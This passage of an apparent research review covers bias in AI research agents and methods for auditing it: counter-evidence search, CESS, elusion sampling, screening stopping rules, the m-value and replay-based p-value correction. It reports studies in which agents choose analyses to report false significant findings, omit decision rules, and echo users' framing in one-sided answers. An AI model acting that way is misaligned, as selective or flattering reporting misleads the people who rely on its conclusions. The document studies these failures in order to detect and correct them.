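The false lead made switching less common in eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no record, 87% with the irrelevant record and 23.5% with the false lead. For the other seven, the false lead lowered the share of runs with a switch by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant record. Most of these models still switched in at least four out of five runs.

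People sometimes persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for it. The researchers found no sign of this in the models, which were about as likely to switch whether the prompt described the earlier work as their own or another assistant's. A simpler explanation for the models' persistence is that the record of earlier work fills their context with names and search terms from the false lead.

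### Failing to find, open or use counter-evidence

In a third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. Each world had three documents supporting the right answer and three supporting the wrong one. Those supporting the right answer were first-hand records from the time, so an agent that compared the sources had good grounds to choose correctly. The agent could make eight tool calls.

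The suggestion lowered accuracy in six models. Counter-evidence here means a document that supported the right answer. The table shows how the suggestion affected the share of runs in which counter-evidence appeared in the search results and the share in which the agent opened any. The last column shows how often agents that opened counter-evidence still answered incorrectly, first without the suggestion and then with it.

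| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Drop in finding counter-evidence (points) | Drop in opening it (points) | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |

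The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, but they usually answered correctly when they opened it. Luna included the wrong person's name in 14% of its queries without the suggestion and 79% with it. Because the search tool matches keywords, these queries mainly returned documents that named the wrong person. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just repeating a name from the question.

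Qwen3-Next usually found counter-evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as before, but followed the user's suggestion more often afterwards. MiniMax opened it slightly less often and also made more errors after opening it.

The researchers detected no loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They excluded Fable 5 because the number of empty responses depended on whether the user had made a suggestion.

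These failures need different remedies. If an agent failed to find or open a document, an auditor may be able to estimate what the search left out. Such an estimate won't help with GLM-5 or Haiku, which read the counter-evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

The experiment also can't separate confirmation bias from deference to the user. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by −6 to +9.5 points compared with no hypothesis, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically detectable. But an agent can't guess a fictional author's name, so its own hypothesis was probably vaguer than the user's. A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so deference can help.

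### Why reading more counter-evidence doesn't always help

One possible remedy is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis. Xiao and Yu tried this with six models after the user had made the same wrong suggestion.

| Model | Change in opening counter-evidence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
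| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

A simple formula helps to explain these results. Let $o$ be the chance that the agent opens counter-evidence, $a$ its accuracy when it does and $b$ its accuracy when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is

$$o\,a + (1-o)\,b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, raising $o$ changes overall accuracy by the increase in $o$ times $a-b$. Sol almost always answered correctly after opening counter-evidence, so opening more of it helped a lot. GLM-5's opening rate rose by 1.5 points, which could explain at most 1.5 of the 30.1 points it gained in accuracy. The instruction must have changed how GLM-5 used the documents it was already reading.

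MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The extra opening can't explain the whole drop, even if it turned a right answer into a wrong one every time. The instruction probably also made MiniMax worse at weighing what it read, although the experiment doesn't show how.

The second instruction was to read at least one source for each candidate answer the agents had seen. It raised Sol's accuracy by 21 points and Luna's by 16.5, about half as much as the first instruction. The gains were probably smaller because these models often didn't see the other candidate at all, so they had no second source to open. MiniMax's accuracy fell by 12.5 points.

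The researchers describe these tests as exploratory. All the documents were also very short, usually under 20 words, so an agent might handle conflicting evidence differently in a long medical paper.

### One-sided answers from deep research products

People who use commercial research agents often ask questions that already suggest an answer. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave several products 168 questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

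The rates below are from August 2025, and the companies may have changed their products since then.

| Product | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |

Ordinary AI search engines had similar rates, between about 50% and just over 80%, so longer research didn't reliably produce more balanced answers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to two opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the user's framing each time.

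The study examined the final answers and their sources, so it can't show whether a product failed to find opposing evidence, ignored it or left it out of the report. A one-sided answer may also be right if the evidence strongly favours one side. But if the answer changes sides when the question is reworded, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

### Exploring several hypotheses before choosing one

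An agent can also avoid relying on a single hypothesis from the start. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed searches to find the first mistake the agent didn't recover from. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require combining many clues from the web, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of direction. On GAIA, where the searches are more straightforward, only about 6% did.

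In successful searches on BrowseComp, agents tended to both investigate specific candidates, instead of searching for general clues, and switch between candidates. Agents that investigated specific candidates but seldom switched succeeded only 25% of the time, and those that switched often without specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time.

The researchers built both habits into a system called HypoSearch. When several directions look plausible, it proposes up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search for each. The searches have no access to one another's results, which prevents an early find in one from influencing the rest. Each search returns a summary of the evidence for and against its hypothesis and of what remains uncertain. Another agent compares the summaries, then either answers or proposes better hypotheses for another round.

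With the model Qwen3.5-122B, HypoSearch answered 60.0% of questions correctly on a small version of BrowseComp, compared with 46.7% for a single search. Most of this gain may come from searching more, because running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%. HypoSearch had a clearer advantage in tool calls, using about 29% fewer than five full searches with the same model.

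HypoSearch, like expected information gain, depends on the quality of its initial list of hypotheses. On a Chinese version of BrowseComp, it sometimes did worse than the same number of ordinary searches when it had only a few hypotheses, but it did better with all three models tested when it had five. Zhou and colleagues also found that branching on every question was less accurate than branching only when the direction was unclear (63.3% versus 66.7% with the model Kimi-K25).

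## Estimating what a document search left out

Better search habits make one-sided searches less common, but someone reading a single report still needs to know whether its search was one-sided. Xiao and colleagues' method for this, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), uses the documents an agent opened to estimate which conclusion the whole candidate pool supports. Lawyers and medical reviewers use an older method, reading a random sample of the documents the search left out.

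### How CESS works

CESS has five steps:

1. An auditor fixes the candidate pool and a rule for scoring each document from −1 to +1. A medical study's score is the probability that it found a significant increase in the outcome, minus the probability that it found a significant decrease. The target is the average score of the pool.
2. A model predicts every document's score before the search starts.
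3. The search system logs two probabilities in each round: $p_t$, the chance of selecting the document that the agent opened, and $s_t$, the chance that the search would last until that round.
4. The auditor compares the predictions with the actual scores of the opened documents and uses the weighted errors to correct the average prediction.
5. The auditor keeps only part of this correction, because the full correction varies too much in a short search.

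Suppose the pool has $N$ documents and the agent opens $T$ of a possible $K$. Let $Y_t$ be the score of the document opened in round $t$, $m_t$ its predicted score and $\bar m$ the average prediction over the pool. The full correction gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{raw}} = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

This is the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with $s_t$ added to correct for stopping. Suppose the agent in the four-document example may open at most two documents, and stops half the time when the first is supporting. If it continues after a supporting document, $s_2$ is 0.5, so the second document counts double to make up for the runs that stopped.

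Suppose also that the model predicted +0.5 for each supporting document and −0.5 for each opposing one. If the agent opens a supporting document and then an opposing one, the two weighted errors are 0.5/(4 × 0.4) = 0.31 and −0.5/(4 × 0.1 × 0.5) = −2.5. The raw estimate is half their sum, or −1.09. This estimate is useless, because the true average is 0 and no pool could average less than −1, even though raw estimates are right on average over many runs.

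CESS therefore moves the estimate back towards the prediction:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{CESS}} = \bar m + \lambda\,(\hat\theta_{\text{raw}} - \bar m),$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. It also replaces any result outside the range from −1 to +1 with the nearer limit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate in the example becomes −0.55.

Shrinking the correction brings back some bias. In the main medical test, $\lambda$ was about 0.55, so about 45% of any error in the average prediction would remain, even if the probabilities were logged perfectly.

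If the agent could never have opened some of the documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single estimate. Let $\rho$ be the unreachable share of the pool and $\theta_+$ the average score of the reachable documents. The pool average $\theta^*$ then satisfies

$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+ - \rho \;\le\; \theta^* \;\le\; (1-\rho)\,\theta_+ + \rho.$$

The range is $2\rho$ wide, before allowing for chance error in the estimate of $\theta_+$. In one simulation, Xiao and colleagues made the agent's choices deterministic, which left 3.6% of documents reachable on average. The range contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but it was about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide.

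### How well CESS worked

The main test used 200 questions from medical reviews, with about 16 candidate studies per question. Two language models each searched for four rounds under three document orders, for 1,200 runs. The second test used a public research agent on 36 debate questions, with two document orders and three repetitions, for 216 runs. Its main results cover the first two documents the agent opened in each run.

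In the table, "error" is the average distance between the estimate and the pool's true average. "Order effect" is the average change in the estimate when the search tool ranks supporting documents first instead of opposing ones.

| Estimate | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: order effect | Public agent: error | Public agent: order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
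| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction, no shrinking | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the opened documents, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical reviews and 60.1% with the public agent. It reduced the order effect by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively.

Much of the larger improvements with the public agent came from the predictions. A model that did not use the search at all had an error of 0.240, and adding the opened documents and logged probabilities only lowered it to 0.229. On the medical reviews, the predictions and the full correction both did worse than the average of the opened documents, and only the shrunken combination did better.

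Shrinking also makes an estimate less sensitive to document order, because the prediction doesn't depend on the order. With the public agent, $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the order effect for CESS is exactly half that of the full correction.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compared CESS with a simpler form of shrinking in 28 settings. When they adjusted the two methods to have equal error, CESS had a smaller order effect in 10 settings and they detected no difference in the other 18. When they instead matched the order effects, CESS had a larger error in 10 settings and a smaller one in 3.

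A longer test on the debate questions, with up to ten rounds, helps to explain this. Using the logged selection probabilities made the estimate more stable, lowering the order effect from 0.435 to 0.161, but barely changed the error (0.310 with them, 0.307 without them). In the same test, a constant guess based on other questions had a lower error, 0.279.

These tests also gave CESS conditions that an ordinary research agent doesn't provide. The researchers fixed the pool in advance and replaced the public agent's search tool with one that selected documents at random with known probabilities. Every document had at least about a 1% chance of selection. In the ten-round test, a language model recommended whether to stop, and the software then stopped with a probability of either 75% or 10%, depending on the recommendation. The logs therefore record the probabilities behind these random choices,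 and a developer would have to build the same kind of randomness into an agent before using CESS.

The target is also limited because a small, weak study counts as much as a large trial, and because the medical scores record the direction of a result but not the size of the effect. An auditor could give better studies more weight, but would have to choose the weights in advance.

### Correcting a search versus measuring its effect

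An auditor might also want to know how much the agent's search policy changed what it read. Xiao and colleagues prove that correcting two searches with CESS and comparing the results can't measure this. If an estimator averages to the pool's true value under every policy, the difference between its estimates for any two policies averages to zero.

Suppose one search tool favours the two supporting documents in the four-document pool, and another favours the two opposing ones equally strongly. The first document an agent opens has an average score of +0.6 with the first tool and −0.6 with the second, a difference of 1.2. A full correction removes this difference, and both estimates average 0. The correction has worked, but the corrected estimates don't show how strongly the tools affected what the agents read.

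Measuring that effect requires changing the policy and comparing what the agent opens. The researchers did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions. They varied how documents were selected (by the agent's policy or uniformly at random) and when the search ended (when the agent chose to stop or after ten rounds). They ran each of the four combinations three times on each of 200 questions with each of two models. When the agent could choose when to stop, it stopped after about five rounds on average.

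The selection policy's effect on a given question was fairly repeatable, with a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repetitions. The stopping policy's effect had a reliability of only 0.10, so three repetitions are too few to estimate reliably how stopping affects a particular question.

The difference between two CESS estimates was a poor substitute for the measured selection effect. Its rank correlation with that effect was 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other, and fell to −0.03 and 0.09 when every run used the same queries. The theorem follows from simple algebra, so this experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. But the experiment does show that the problem remains after shrinking, when the theorem no longer strictly applies.

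### Reading a random sample of the rest

If nobody logged the agent's selection probabilities, an auditor can randomly sample the unread documents afterwards to estimate what the search missed. Reading the opened documents more closely can't provide that estimate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with two hypothetical pools that share the same selected documents. None of the other documents is relevant in the first pool and all of them are in the second, so the selected documents can't show which pool is the real one.

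Suppose the auditor draws 299 unread documents at random and none is relevant. If 1% of the unread documents were relevant, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the unread documents are relevant. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives doctors a shortcut for the same calculation. After $n$ operations without a complication, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about $3/n$.

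Stronger guarantees require much larger samples. With 10,000 unread documents, finding no relevant ones in a sample of about 300 rules out 100 or more missed documents. Ruling out ten or more takes a sample of about 2,600, and ruling out even one takes 9,500. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can do much better when nothing is missing, even if it chooses each document based on the earlier ones.

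Lawyers call this check an elusion test, because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. The law firm Sidley describes its use in a patent dispute over a portable neck fan. According to the decision published by FindLaw, one party sampled 2,397 documents from a set of 590,706 and found two that it should have handed over. That suggests about 490 such documents in the whole set, with an upper 95% limit of about 1,550. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that a court has also required the test for an ordinary keyword search.

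A search can miss most of the relevant documents even when only a small share of the unread ones are relevant. Suppose an agent found 50 relevant documents and left 10,000 unread. If a sample of 299 unread documents contains no relevant ones, the agent could still have missed 100. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, would then be only a third.

The result is also misleading if the agent repeats the check until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which reviewers sample the unread documents, resume the search if they find a relevant one, and then sample again. If 1% of the unread documents were relevant at every check, five independent samples of 299 documents would have a 22% chance of including at least one with no relevant documents. An auditor who plans for up to ten checks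 could allow each an error probability of 0.5%, which raises the required sample from 299 documents to 528.

These calculations also assume that the auditor recognises every relevant document. If a language model reads the documents and notices only 80% of the relevant ones, finding none in a sample of 299 supports a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow for such errors, but only if the auditor knows the reader's minimum detection rate.

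A random sample can also show which way the unread evidence points. Suppose a pool contains 200 relevant studies, and the agent read 20 with an average score of +0.6. The auditor reads 30 of the other 180 at random and finds an average of 0. The estimate for the pool is then (20 × 0.6 + 180 × 0)/200 = +0.06. If the unread scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the estimate's standard error is about 0.1. This method estimates the same quantity as CESS without predictions or logged probabilities, but the auditor has to read 30 more studies.

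### When to stop screening

Medical reviewers who screen search results with software have to decide when to stop, much as the agent does. They mark some abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, and a model uses these labels to rank the rest. Relevant abstracts tend to come early, so reviewers could save a lot of work by stopping before the end, but they don't know how many relevant ones remain.

One common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which, with a limit of 50, the worst 5% of runs could find 53% or less of the relevant documents.

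Under another rule, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop once they have found that many, or a target share of them. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives an example with 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. Reviewers aiming for a recall of 95% would stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate would be so high that they would never stop.

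Under their own rule, reviewers stop the ranked screening and switch to random sampling. Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant documents, want a recall of at least 95%, and have 2,000 documents left to screen. They have missed the target if 11 or more of those are relevant. If they draw about 480 of them at random and none is relevant, they can reject that possibility with 95% confidence and stop.

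Lewis and colleagues hide a random sample of known relevant documents among the rest and wait for the screening to find them. For a target recall of 80%, stopping after finding 80% of the hidden documents tends to be too early, because chance can make the search look better than it is. With 14 hidden documents, a valid rule requires finding all 14. If recall were still below 80%, the chance of having found them all would be less than $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. With 50 hidden documents, finding 45 is enough. Reviewers set the required number in advance, so they can check their progress as often as they like.

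*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. The table gives some results for a target recall of 80%. When a search reaches that target, some records are still unscreened. Extra work is the share of those records that reviewers still had to screen.

| Stopping method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Average extra work |
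|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 98% | 23% |
| Hidden relevant documents | 1% | 97% | 42% |
| Extrapolation from the initial sample | 45% | 79% | 8% |
| Fitting a curve to the finds so far | 32% | 76% | 35% |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only method in the comparison that never stopped before its target, but it usually stopped late. Müller-Hansen helped develop the test and also took part in the comparison. The comparison applied each rule to documents that a model had already ranked, so it apparently used a variant of the test that treats ranked documents as if they were a random sample. This variant is cautious if the ranking is at least as good as chance, but it lacks the guarantee that random sampling provides.

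Many rules failed because the search went through stretches without finding anything new. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model got stuck and later found another cluster of relevant documents. A research agent that keeps repeating similar queries could make the same mistake, taking a lack of new results as a sign that nothing is left to find.

Researchers don't always report how they decided when to stop screening records. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found 96 reviews in which software excluded some records without a person reading them. In 57 of these, the researchers didn't state their stopping criteria.

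High recall isn't always worth the effort. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a few large, high-quality studies often settle a medical question, and proposes stopping once the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the cost of further reading and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Such a rule could be risky for an agent whose search is one-sided, since the agent's estimate might look settled only because it kept finding similar studies. Reading a random sample of the unread documents would help check for this.

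### The open web has no list of documents

All these audits need a list of the documents the agent could have read. A medical review has one, because the researchers download every record that matches their database search before they start screening. An agent on the open web has only a search engine, which shows a few results for each query, so an auditor can't draw a random sample of the documents it didn't show.

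The web also changes between the search and the audit, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests research agents on a fixed collection of documents, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) includes a test setting based on a Wikipedia snapshot from July 2026. *DR³-Eval* (2026) compared its own fixed collection with live web search and found no obvious systematic difference in the agents' performance. This finding makes a fixed collection useful for comparing agents, but doesn't show that the collection has the same balance of supporting and opposing evidence as the web.

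An auditor could create a pool of documents by writing a list of neutral queries in advance and saving the first 100 results for each. The audit would cover only those results. It would also miss any bias that the agent's search and the auditor's queries share, for example because both use the same search engine.

Another approach is to estimate the number of missing documents from the overlap between several searches. If many relevant documents each turn up in only one search, there are probably others that no search has found. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this idea to document screening. In its simplest form, if $f_1$ documents appear in exactly one search and $f_2$ in exactly two, the estimated number of missing documents is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. If $f_1 = 20$ and $f_2 = 10$, the estimate is 20. Searches by copies of the same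 agent tend to find the same documents, which would make this estimate too low.

When the unreachable share is unknown, Xiao and colleagues suggest trying different values for it. Suppose the documents an agent could reach have an average score of +0.4. If every unreachable document opposed the conclusion as strongly as possible, with a score of −1, they would have to make up at least 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of all documents to bring the overall average to zero or below. If they averaged −0.4 instead, they would have to make up at least half.

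## Detecting and correcting an agent's choice of analysis

An agent can read a balanced set of documents, receive complete and accurate data, and still reach a biased conclusion by choosing which analysis to report. In the treatment example, it could measure recovery after one month or after six, keep or drop patients who missed appointments, and adjust for age or not. A statistician could defend any of these choices, but an agent that makes them after seeing the results will tend to report a combination whose result is inflated by chance.

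A reusable holdout can limit the bias from an agent's choice of analysis if someone puts it between the agent and the data beforehand. If the agent gets the whole dataset at once, an auditor has to detect the selection or correct for it afterwards.

### How defensible choices produce false results

Suppose a treatment has no effect on any of six independent outcomes. An agent that tests all six and reports the smallest p-value will report one below 0.05 in $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$ of studies, even though it fabricates nothing and each test has a false positive rate of 5%. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and warned that undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present anything as significant.

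Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that the problem can arise even if the analyst runs only one test, and called this the garden of forking paths. Suppose an agent notices that older patients seem to have responded more strongly than younger ones, and tests the effect only in the older group. If the younger patients had seemed to respond more, it would have tested them instead. With two groups of equal size and no real effect, this single test has a false positive rate of $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, the same as if the agent had run both tests and reported the smaller p-value. Counting the tests in the agent's log would not reveal the problem, because the agent ran only one.

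### What AI analysts report

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with agents built on four language models. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own variables, model and test. One hypothesis was that people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

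A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs for faults like inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Among the runs that passed, estimates for the TV news question still ranged from negative to positive. Human analysts disagree similarly. When 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence that they do and 9 did not.

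The prompt also affected the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% with a neutral one. It caught some of the bad analyses but did not remove the differences between prompts.

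Samuel Asher and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in February 2026. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that explicit prompts could make such agents inflate their estimates, but neutral or directional prompts alone shifted the estimates only modestly.

A prompt can also change an agent's conclusion without much changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of Claude Code's reports supported the hypothesis. The share rose to 90% when the researchers told it to look for supporting results, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

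An agent with many estimates needs a rule for drawing a conclusion from them, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code had left out its rule instead of loosening it. The agent misinterpreted estimates that were much the same as before, so correcting the p-values would not fix this error.

Agents also report false findings when nobody hints at a preferred answer. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes and two follow-up dates. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants.

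| Agent | Reports that led with a p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 |

In a companion simulation, the researchers ran the analyses Luna had chosen on new data with no real effect, and the analyses gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The tests were therefore sound, and the high false positive rates in the table come from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

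### The m-value

Miao and colleagues looked for a way to detect this kind of selection when each analysis is defensible. They gave agents personas with opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report.

On the immigration question, the gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with those views. The agents' estimates were almost the same in the first round. The gap grew as the agents tried different models, and grew further when they chose which one to report.

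An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports on the four questions. Human experts read a sample of 40 reports, and a majority agreed with the reviewer on 31 of them. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from its integrity. A review of a single finished analysis mainly tests that ability.

The m-value compares a reported result with the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. If $t$ is the reported result, then

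$$m = 2\min\{\text{share of analyses with results} \le t,\ \text{share with results} \ge t\}.$$

For example, if agents produce 100 analyses and four have a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be if the same analysis were run on different data.

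For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to collect 4,392 analyses that had passed review. The analyses came from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral prompts. They divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-score. The middle 95% of the z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a clearly significant result in either direction.

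Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, which could also make the human results unusual.

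An m-value depends on which analyses an auditor compares the result with. If an enthusiastic persona added ten analyses to the earlier example, all with results higher than the reported one, the m-value would rise from 0.08 to 0.25, even though the data and the reported analysis had stayed the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend publishing the procedure behind the comparison. A low m-value also doesn't mean a result is wrong, because an analysis might be unusual only in that it deals with a serious flaw in the data that the others ignore.

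Personas may no longer be a good way to generate a range of analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original study. Among the agents that passed review, 13 of 18 with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. But with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

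Alizadeh and colleagues had similar results with two models that came between these generations. A prompt that gave the researcher anti-immigration views changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. However, the newer models still select results. Luna ignored its persona in the immigration experiment but reported 97 false findings when asked for something compelling.

### Reporting every analysis

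Researchers can also run a multiverse analysis, which means trying every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reporting the whole range of results instead of choosing one. Jessica (2026) writes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that coding agents have made it trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis.

The list of combinations could itself depend on the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes how agents reanalysed 324 papers under rules that prevent this. An agent had to fix the list and the statistical tests before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data could not compare outcomes between treated and untreated cases. These rules suit a reanalysis of a published claim better than open-ended research, where an agent may need to follow up on something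 unexpected.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent explore freely and correct its p-value afterwards. Their method estimates how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a small p-value. A human researcher can't forget the data and start again, but an auditor can replay an agent with the same prompt and no memory of its first run. The method has six steps:

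1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value, and saves code that repeats only the analysis it chose.
2. The auditor draws random subsamples of the data, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved code on each.
3. The auditor sorts the subsamples into two groups. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is no higher than the original one, and unfavourable otherwise.
4. The auditor replays the agent on subsamples from both groups.
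5. Each replay describes the statistical model and hypothesis it chose, then compares them with the original agent's description and decides whether they match.
6. The auditor uses the share of matches in each group to correct the original p-value.

No participant appears twice in a subsample, so each subsample looks like a smaller study of the same kind. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws with replacement and would repeat some participants. The agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis.

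Let $p$ be the reported p-value, $a_1$ the share of matches in the favourable group and $a_0$ the share in the unfavourable group. If there is no effect, a p-value of $p$ or less occurs with probability $p$. The overall chance of choosing the analysis is therefore $p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$. The selection multiplier and the corrected p-value are

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda\,p.$$

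If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If it chooses the analysis only in favourable subsamples, the corrected p-value is 1.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the correction with an agent that has two analyses to choose from. Suppose there is no effect, and the agent picks the first analysis with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is that analysis's p-value. It picks the first analysis 99% of the time when $p = 0.01$, but only 10% of the time when $p = 0.9$. Every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it picks the first analysis half the time overall. The chance that it picks the first analysis and $p$ is at most 0.05 is

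$$\int_0^{0.05} (1-t)\,dt = 0.05 - \frac{0.05^2}{2} = 0.04875.$$

Dividing by one half gives 0.0975, so a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 9.75% among the studies in which the agent reports the first analysis.

The same calculation corrects any p-value to $2p - p^2$. A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, and only reported values below about 0.0253 stay below 0.05. When the agent reports the first analysis, the corrected value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time if there is no effect, so the correction restores the intended false positive rate. The formula also fits the earlier example of testing whichever age group seems to respond more strongly, because reporting the smaller of two independent p-values produces the same distortion.

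In this example, the selection rule is known. The replays are needed because nobody can write down the rule that a language model follows.

### Checking the method against known rules

To test the method, the researchers gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 analyses of immigration and welfare support, with three instructions for choosing among them. One analysis they had named in advance happened to give the most negative result in the full data, so all three instructions led to the same report, with a p-value of 0.026. The researchers could calculate the exact correction because they knew the rules for choosing an analysis.

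| Instruction | Matches in favourable subsamples | Matches in unfavourable subsamples | Corrected p-value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the named analysis | 100% | 100% | 0.026 | 0.026 |
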